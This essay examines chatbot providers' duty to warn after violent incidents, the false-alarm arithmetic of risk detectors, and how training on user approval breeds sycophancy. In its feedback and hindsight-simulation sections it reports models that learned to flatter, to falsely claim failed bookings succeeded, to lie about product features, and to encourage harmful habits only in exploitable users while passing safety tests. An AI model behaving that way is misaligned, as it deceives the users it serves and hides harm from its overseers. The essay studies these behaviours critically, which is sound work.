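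A stalking case fits Tarasoff better because a therapist with the information OpenAI allegedly had would have known whom to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn anyone named in his chats.

Corley had not ruled on the duty by early December. On 3 December she ordered the parties to make public most of the chat material in the complaints, with limited redactions. On 17 December she was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

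### What a provider knows when only software has read the chat

People at OpenAI read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, raise a harder question, because nobody at the company appears to have read the suspect's conversations before the attack. The suspect, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty, and a judge has moved his trial to June 2027.

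Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of those killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her complaint alleges that anyone who had read all of Ikner's conversations would have realised he was about to attack people, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). Reese Gourley, a student who survived, sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" and never escalated the conversations to a human, according to WFSU's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

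OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage the crime. In September, it told the Florida court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them again (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The court had not ruled on the duty to warn by early December.

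Whether OpenAI "knew" depends partly on whether a company can be treated as knowing what its software detects. Companies are normally treated as knowing what their employees learn at work, but a program is not an employee. Still, a factory owner who installs a fire alarm can hardly excuse himself by saying that nobody was in the control room when it rang. The Tarasoff duty also covers what a therapist should have determined, so a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable company would have made sure someone read the worst conversations.

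A suit against Google falls between these cases. Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son died by suicide, and that the company never restricted it. Lior thinks such warnings could support a duty to protect the user. She also worries that if the duty depends on knowledge, a company might stop monitoring to avoid learning that users are in danger. She expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, but a company could still set a high threshold for flags and say it was protecting privacy.

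Once a company knows about a danger, it usually has some power to act. OpenAI had the attacker's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI closed her account instead, which protected very little because she opened another. Banning a suicidal user could be harmful, as it would end what may be the only conversation in which the user admits to being in danger.

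### From detection to the police

OpenAI has described most of the steps it takes:

1. **Detection.** Software scores conversations for signs of self-harm or violence. A single message may look harmless, so OpenAI also looks for patterns within and across conversations.
2. **Crisis referral.** ChatGPT's reply encourages a distressed user to seek help and gives the number of a crisis line. No human has to be involved.
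3. **Human review.** If the software flags a possible threat to others, a reviewer decides whether to close the account and whether to notify the police.
4. **Parental alerts.** Since September 2025 a parent can link an account to a teenager's. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review it and may alert the parent, without sending the whole conversation.
5. **Police referral.** OpenAI refers threats to others that it considers imminent and credible. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. A month later it announced an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

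OpenAI also said in August 2025 that it was exploring letting users name trusted contacts in advance, whom ChatGPT could reach in a severe case. Lior suggests something similar for adults.

Each step can fail. A parental alert is useless if the teenager never linked the account, and it may be harmful if the parent is causing the distress. Independent researchers have mostly tested the replies. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. ChatGPT never directly answered the highest-risk questions, but it directly answered 78% of those in the next category. Early in 2026 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health with written cases. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies, and its crisis message appeared less reliably when a suicidal user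 described a specific method than when the user did not.

Chatbots can also miss danger when a user expresses it indirectly. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a question clearly relevant to suicide. GPT-4o answered it as an ordinary request for information. Newer models may do better on all these tests. Outsiders can't test the later steps, because only the provider knows which conversations its software flagged and what the reviewers decided.

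### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent, and that software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (1,500) | 1,350 | 150 |
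| Not at risk (998,500) | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{1{,}350}{1{,}350 + 9{,}985} \approx 12\%.$$

The detector wrongly flags about seven users for every one it rightly flags, because users who are not at risk far outnumber those who are. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag only about 0.14% of the users who are not at risk, rather than 1%.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens next. If $p$ is the chance that a flag is right, $B$ the benefit of acting when it is right and $C$ the cost of acting when it is wrong, then acting is worthwhile only if

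$$p \times B > (1-p) \times C.$$

At 12%, the benefit has to be more than about 7.4 times the harm. Showing a hotline number easily passes this test if it helps at all, since a person who doesn't need it loses only a few seconds. But Ajmani and colleagues note that although crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, few people call when a number appears out of context. Many of the 53 Americans they surveyed, all of whom had used AI in a mental health crisis, had turned to it because they had no access to a professional or feared being a burden, so merely telling them to contact a human may not get them to do it. Ajmani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should instead try to make the user more willing to contact someone, while reducing any intention to do harm.

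Sending the police based on the same flag would be indefensible. If ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, the detector would wrongly flag about 12 million of them a week. Human reviewers could remove many of these mistakes. If they confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But they would still confirm false flags on about 600,000 people a week. At 15 minutes per flag, the work would require about 85,000 full-time reviewers.

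A correct flag also doesn't mean that someone is about to die. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure of 12.8 million American adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023, and about 49,000 Americans died by suicide that year. Planned attacks on others are rarer. If, hypothetically, one user in a million were planning an attack, a detector with the same error rates would be right about once in 11,000 flags. Police referral for violence therefore depends almost entirely on reviewers who can tell a plan from a story, a joke or an outburst of anger.

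### Privacy, trust and the police

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that after Tumbler Ridge, AI companies should be made more open rather than made to report more users to the police. A broad duty to report would encourage companies to read more of what people write, and governments might then want it for other purposes. Lior accepts that this is a risk but thinks the duty is easier to justify for a chatbot than for a therapist, because the law protects chatbot users' secrets less. That seems backwards to me, because users confide in ChatGPT whether or not the law protects them, and weak protection may be a reason to strengthen it.

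Clark's worry that patients will stop confiding is at least as serious for chatbots. Some people choose a chatbot because no human will know what they said. If they learn that a stranger may read it and call the police, they may say less, or move to a chatbot whose provider doesn't monitor conversations. Defenders of a duty can reply that therapists have the same problem and deal with it by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the first session. A provider could do the same in a sentence before the first personal conversation, rather than in its privacy policy. Trusted contacts would be better still for suicidal adults, since the user would decide in advance who may know.

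Police visits can themselves be dangerous. In the Washington Post's count of people shot dead by American police since 2015, about one in five showed signs of mental illness. Few of those encounters were welfare checks, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of a welfare check. Someone could also type threats into another person's account to get armed officers sent to that person's home. The 988 Lifeline, the American crisis line, says fewer than 2% of its contacts lead to an emergency dispatch. Its counsellors can ask a caller what is happening before they send anyone, but a reviewer reading a transcript usually can't.

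These objections count heavily against sending police to suicidal adults, and OpenAI's August 2025 policy seems right to me on that point. They count less against referring the Tumbler Ridge account, where reviewers had already read the conversations and other people's lives were at stake. It is less clear what a referral would have achieved. The campus police knew about Poddar and let him go, and the RCMP might have done the same after speaking to the attacker. Even if they had taken the threat seriously, they might not have protected the school, because the target she had reportedly discussed was a mall.

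Bowen Wan would probably have triggered at most the first of these steps, since the software screens for suicide and violence. She also needed a much less drastic response than a police visit. A detector for people who are stopping an anti-seizure drug could be wrong seven times out of eight and still be worth having, if all it did was stop the schedule and tell the user to ring their neurologist that day.

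## What a model learns from its users' approval

A warning to one user in danger does not change the model for anyone else, but feedback from users can change later versions. ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with its replies, and OpenAI has used the clicks to train later versions. A chatbot therefore does get some feedback on its advice, but this feedback mostly records whether the user liked the reply, which can differ a good deal from whether the reply helped.

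### From a click to the next version

Suppose a man asks whether he can skip tonight's anti-seizure tablet, because it makes him slow and he has an interview in the morning. The chatbot tells him warmly that one missed dose will be fine, and he clicks the thumbs-up. A provider can store his message, the reply and the click, and use many such records to train a reward model to predict whether a user will approve of a reply. The next version of the chatbot, trained on that model's scores in RLHF, is then more likely to write replies like this one.

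If the man later has a seizure, the stored record stays the same unless he goes back to the reply and changes his rating. The record would then contain a thumbs-down but no mention of the seizure.

Providers don't train on approval alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists other things that the company rewards, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec. A lot then depends on the weights. If $s$ is a reply's score on everything else, $a$ its predicted approval and $w$ the weight on approval, the total is

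$$R = s + w \times a.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious reply about the tablet has $s = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, while an agreeable one has $s = 0.6$ and $a = 0.9$. The cautious reply scores higher when $w$ is below 0.5, and the agreeable one scores higher when $w$ is above it. An engineer who raises $w$ because users seem happier across all conversations can therefore make the chatbot less careful about epilepsy drugs without anyone deciding that it should be.

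### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including one to memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed, so the clicks may not have been the main cause.

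Before releasing the update, the company ran automatic tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares the results, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone. None of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy.

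OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The test was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win, so a version that had become better at pleasing people was likely to pass.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the fuller explanation but thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. "I don't think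 we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote.

The rollback cannot have removed the whole problem if the Wan family's allegations are true. Bowen Wan asked about her dose in January 2026, more than eight months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, so she was talking to a version of GPT-4o that the company considered more balanced.

### Why GPT-4o came back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Some had become attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) describes the reaction more mildly, saying that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

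When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million or more weekly users, it was about 800,000 people. Businesses could keep using the model in their own products.

The protesters had a reasonable complaint. They were adults who knew what they used the model for, often creative work, and a company that overrules its users for their own good needs a better reason than dislike of flattery. But their protest was also a form of approval, and OpenAI acted on it. The company says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which give users more control over warmth and enthusiasm.

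*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that this kind of training made wrong answers about 7.6 percentage points more likely on ordinary questions, and about 11 points more likely when the user had stated a belief. A provider that trains for warmth therefore can't assume it is changing only the tone. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had the same fault, though, since a provider can train for warmth and accuracy together.

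### Models that learned to game simulated users

Five months before the update, researchers had produced a much more extreme result in the laboratory. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best and worst rated conversations, collected new conversations with the result, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

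| Simulated situation | What the model came to do |
|---|---|
| A user wants to return to a harmful habit and likes encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, and would enjoy it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

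Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so in another experiment the researchers had only 2% of the simulated users do so. The trained model encouraged those users' drug habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. The users' background notes implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which is a plainer clue than a real user would usually give, but the results were similar when the notes left this out.

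The usual remedies worked badly. Using safety examples for up to 75% of the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Removing harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable.

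These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models were small, no real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. Evidence from commercial chatbots has since been milder. The GPT-4o update flattered users in general, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it targeted gullible users. But the update confirmed that ratings from real users can push a model in this direction and that ordinary tests can miss it. Selective harm would also be harder to find than general flattery, because the average user would have nothing to complain about.

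### Advice about quarrels

Real people do seem to prefer flattering advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than humans, by which they mean 49 percentage points, a larger gap than a 49% relative increase. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, a gap of 48 points. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows that even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the humans.

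The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault, choosing only cases in which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The finding held up when the researchers tried other human judges, so it may not be explained by Reddit's users being harsher than most people. The models also don't seem merely to have more lenient morals. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites another test in which, in 48% of cases, models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

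Cheng's group ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such advice affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 of them recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse or to disapprove of their behaviour. Those it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other experiments, where people imagined a quarrel, endorsement lowered willingness to repair the relationship by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose behaviour had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose behaviour had been endorsed.

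Participants still preferred the endorsing advice. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Many called it objective or fair. Positive feedback from these participants would have rewarded the advice that made them less likely to resolve the quarrel.

The lack of a neutral chatbot is an important limitation of the experiments, because some of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people contrite rather than the endorsing one making them stubborn. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, right after a conversation about a fairly minor conflict. But they cast doubt on two easy remedies. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence, and replacing a warm style with a neutral one did not significantly change their judgments.

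### How users rated harmful conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, drawing on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, which means that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as Claude confirming a delusion or a user handing over one personal decision after another.

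One version of Claude discarded conversations that were obviously irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a stronger version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. No human read the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger version's grades were within one level of a human's. With only four levels, that is a fairly forgiving test, and the researchers say the results are not precise estimates.

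Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Claude could distort a user's picture of reality most often by validating what the user already believed, and invented facts were rare. In some of the worst conversations, users described plots against them and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

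The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The reason is harder to determine, because people who rate conversations are not typical users, and a rating for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply pleased the user or whether they would have liked a better one even more.

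The ratings are most informative where the transcript contained signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, for example by sending an ex-partner a message it had written, and regretted it, but above average when users had adopted a false belief. A provider can therefore learn from a thumbs-down about harm that the user has recognised, but a user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy is likely to approve of the conversation.

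### Why distress makes approval a worse guide

A traveller who follows bad directions finds out within the hour and can click the thumbs-down. People in distress often cannot give this kind of corrective feedback. Reassurance brings relief at once, while the harm from an unsuitable drug schedule or a broken friendship comes later. The state that makes someone vulnerable may also impair their judgment when they rate the response, and users who die or are in hospital do not return to change their ratings.

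Encouragement can also mean something different to a person who is losing touch with reality. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for users' well-being, describes reports in which people told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Relatives who later read the exchanges thought that even routine supportive phrases had become part of the evidence for the delusion. A good therapist can acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing that the neighbours are spying on her. A thumbs-up does not distinguish acknowledgement from agreement, since a user may be pleased with either.

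Sharma and colleagues found that potential disempowerment became more common as signs of vulnerability became more severe, and so did signs that users had come to harm. But severely vulnerable users accounted for only about one conversation in 300, so their ratings barely affect an average. Suppose that 80% of all ratings are positive, and that an update raises this to 81% in ordinary conversations but turns every rating from a severely vulnerable user into a thumbs-down. The new average would be

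$$\frac{299}{300} \times 81\% \approx 80.7\%.$$

The update would still look like an improvement. In reality, some of those users would be delighted with it, which would raise the average further.

Therapists face the same problem, because they can see whether a patient comes back more easily than whether she is recovering. But a therapist who notices that a patient enjoys the sessions and keeps getting worse can change the patient's treatment. A reward model trained on clicks measures users' enjoyment but not whether they are getting worse.

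### Filtering and reweighting

Providers can reply that they know all this and no longer take a user's click as proof that a response was good. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI wrote and graded the test itself. Companies also increasingly train models on examples generated from written principles, which don't depend on any user's mood.

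Sharma's group tested whether a more careful reward signal removes the problem. They used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and the reward model picked the best from samples of increasing size. Larger samples give the reward model's preferences more effect, but disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common among its picks. Anthropic's reward model was therefore better than raw user ratings, which favoured disempowering conversations, but training with it would not have removed the behaviour.

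It is hard to say how sycophantic the chatbots of late 2026 are. Cheng's study appeared in March 2026 but tested models of GPT-4o's generation, and Sharma's data end in December 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable independent test of the main commercial models released since.

Reweighting users' ratings may also miss much of the cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers had published the whole training process. It concludes that the tendency arises mainly before the model is trained on people's preferences, during the first training on ordinary text and the next stage, in which the model imitates example replies that the developers have selected. Earlier research had seemed to locate the cause in the preferences themselves, because agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors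 of which replies people preferred in one of Anthropic's datasets. Commercial models may differ, and the GPT-4o update shows that ratings can make sycophancy worse. But if the 2026 finding holds for commercial models too, a provider could ignore every thumbs-up and still release a sycophantic model. The provider would also find it harder to say that it had only given users what they wanted, since its developers chose the examples.

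## Training on what later happens to users

A provider that distrusts users' ratings could try to train its model on what later happens to the users. If a chatbot told a man to skip his anti-seizure tablet and he had a seizure that night, the reply would receive a low score even if he had clicked the thumbs-up. The harm would affect the model more directly than it would through a lawsuit or a regulator, but only as information, since nobody would punish the model or ask for its reasons.

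### From ratings to welfare

Apart from its penalty for straying too far from the starting model, RLHF looks for a model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the model's reply, $r(x,y)$ is the rating that the reward model predicts for it, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many conversations and replies. To train on outcomes, a provider would replace the rating with the user's later welfare:

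$$\mathbb{E}[\,W_T(y) \mid x\,].$$

Here $W_T(y)$ is how well the user is doing at time $T$, perhaps three months later, if the model gives reply $y$. The bar means "given", so the average covers users whose conversations had reached the point $x$. A reply is good if users do better after it than they would have done after another reply, $y'$, that the model could have given:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,W_T(y) \mid x\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,W_T(y') \mid x\,] > 0.$$

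It would be a mistake to reward replies simply because good outcomes tend to follow them. People whom a chatbot refers to a crisis line probably attempt suicide more often than other users, because the chatbot refers people who are already in danger. No two conversations are identical, so a training program has to group similar ones, and even within a group the chatbot will mostly refer the users who sound worst. Training that doesn't correct for this could teach the model to stop mentioning the crisis line.

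### Why the outcomes are hard to get

A provider seldom knows what a user did after a conversation. To find out, it would have to ask the user or look for medical records, and both take time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a single conversation with an AI had no effect on people's emotional or social health. After a month of conversations, people who had discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A provider that asked users how they felt an hour later would have missed this. But a provider that waits months may get results about a model it has already replaced.

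The users who come to the worst harm are the least likely to report it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for a day and others for two weeks. Even so, 20% did not complete the final survey (14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group). The researchers allowed for this by assuming, roughly, that people who dropped out had the same outcomes as similar people who stayed. That assumption is reasonable in a study of loneliness, but not in a study of deaths. If one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm and 20% of users don't answer, there are 2,000 missing answers for every person seriously harmed, and that person's answer is probably one of them.

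Complete records would still show only what followed the reply that each user received. Nobody can observe how Bowen Wan would have fared if ChatGPT had refused to write the schedule. A provider can estimate average effects by assigning users to different versions at random. It could also try to use old conversations, because a chatbot picks its replies partly by chance and the software can record how probable each one was. The provider would give more weight to users who happened to receive the replies that a new version favours. This works for short conversations, but in long ones the weights multiply. If the new version is 10% more likely to give each of 100 replies, that user's weight is

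$$1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800,$$

and a few such users would determine the whole result.

Long conversations also make credit assignment harder, which means working out which earlier action caused a later result. If half of the 270,000 messages in Wan's chat history were replies, the training program would have to divide the blame for one death among 135,000 of them. The simplest methods would make all of them less likely, including the early ones that recommended medical supervision. A better method trains a second model to predict the user's later welfare at each point in the conversation, and credits each reply with the change in the prediction:

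$$\text{credit} = V(\text{after the reply}) - V(\text{before the reply}),$$

where $V$ is the predicted welfare. A sharp drop after the tapering schedule would then count against the schedule alone. But the second model can make that prediction only if it has learned, from other users' outcomes or from medical knowledge, that such schedules are dangerous.

Collecting outcomes also requires users' consent. A provider could learn of deaths by matching accounts to official records, but only if users identified themselves. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 442 people answered a survey two weeks after the experiment, and 326 shared data about their use of ChatGPT. All of them had already let the researchers monitor that use through their browsers, so ordinary users would presumably be more reluctant. The usage data were useful as a check on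 what people reported. Those who had given up AI for two weeks afterwards reported using it less than the others did, but the usage data showed no significant difference.

### How many users a comparison takes

A large provider could avoid some of these problems by comparing whole versions of its model. Suppose that one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm each month with the present version, and that a new version would reduce this by 20%. If the provider assigns users at random, the number it needs in each group is about

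$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1 = 0.0001$ and $p_2 = 0.00008$ are the two monthly rates of harm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is about 3.5 million users in each group, of whom roughly 350 would come to harm with the old version and 280 with the new one.

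Seven million people are less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI has enough users for such a test. But it would need to find out what happened to nearly all seven million, and the test would take a month, whereas the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was in use for only a few days. Half the participants would get the worse version, and some people will object that the provider knows this. But the provider doesn't know beforehand which version is worse, and without a test it would give one of them to everybody.

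Comparing two versions of a model would not show which sentence caused the harm, because the versions may differ in almost every reply. The provider could change only one rule, such as whether the chatbot writes tapering schedules, but then only users who ask about tapering would provide evidence. If their monthly risk of harm were one in 1,000, the test would need about 350,000 of them in each group. Testing single sentences would require similar numbers of users for each sentence, which is impractical for nearly everything a chatbot says.

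No clinician could run even the first comparison. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson as saying that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who treated all 1,600 would need almost 370 years to observe as many patient-months as the test of the two versions.

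Clinicians learn differently, by investigating single cases. If a patient has a seizure, her neurologist can ask when she last took her tablets, measure the drug in her blood and compare the answers with what he knows about how the drug works. He may still be wrong about the cause, but he has evidence that seven million outcomes would not contain. A provider could similarly have experts investigate individual deaths, although this would be more like an accident inquiry than training.

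### Simulated hindsight

Several of these obstacles disappear if the outcomes are imaginary. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters learn of a simulated outcome before they judge the advice:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who may be a person or another language model.
2. The user makes a decision.
3. A language model acting as a simulator works out what happens next.
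4. A rater judges the advice in the light of that outcome.
5. The training program uses the ratings as in ordinary RLHF.

The method is meant to remove an incentive to mislead. Somebody who rates advice immediately has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself can make her guess too hopeful. In simplified form, her rating reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[\,U(s)\,],$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how good it will turn out to be for the user, and $b$ is what she believes about the world after the conversation. RLHS replaces $b$ with the simulator's own beliefs. The chatbot can't improve its score by changing those beliefs, because the simulator forms them without reading the conversation.

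Liang and colleagues tested this with small open models from Meta that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, but the shopper could not. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying one without it. If she bought a suitable one, her score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid. When the researchers trained a model on immediate ratings from simulated shoppers, the shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their scores fell below zero. The model had learned, for example, to say that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

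The researchers then had 200 people use models trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were about equally satisfied with both models before they learned the outcome (first row). Their immediate ratings would hardly have revealed that one model was misleading them, which matters for chatbots that learn from clicks.

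It is less clear whether the method would work for medical or emotional advice. In the shop, the simulator could look up the right answer in a table, but no table shows what will happen to a particular woman who stops taking lamotrigine. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be somewhat inaccurate, since the chatbot has no incentive to exploit its errors by misleading anyone. That is true, but the errors would still affect what the chatbot learns. If the simulator treated quick tapers as usually harmless, the chatbot would learn to recommend them even without an incentive to mislead. The researchers also say that a simple simulation may not be enough for events that unfold in many stages over a long time.

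If a simulator had the information that a taper was dangerous, a provider could presumably train its chatbot on that information directly. Simulation might still help by reminding raters of risks they know about but overlook when a reply sounds kind. Training on hindsight reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a standard test, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the model trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the model trained on hindsight 66.7%.

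### What trials of chatbots have found

Researchers have also begun to measure real outcomes. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to the therapy chatbot Therabot or to a waiting list. Therabot was more effective than the waiting list for all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about eating.

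Those percentages probably overstate the chatbot's effect, because people who volunteer when they feel bad often improve without treatment. The comparison with the waiting list accounts for that, but it can't show whether Therabot was better than ChatGPT, a therapist or a self-help book. The researchers also built Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, and they warn that such software can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that university students who used Flourish, another purpose-built app, improved in positive feelings relative to a control group, and that their loneliness fell faster over the semester.

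The results for general-purpose chatbots are less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. This first version reported some differences between the groups, but the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found that neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely. Since everybody had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one helped.

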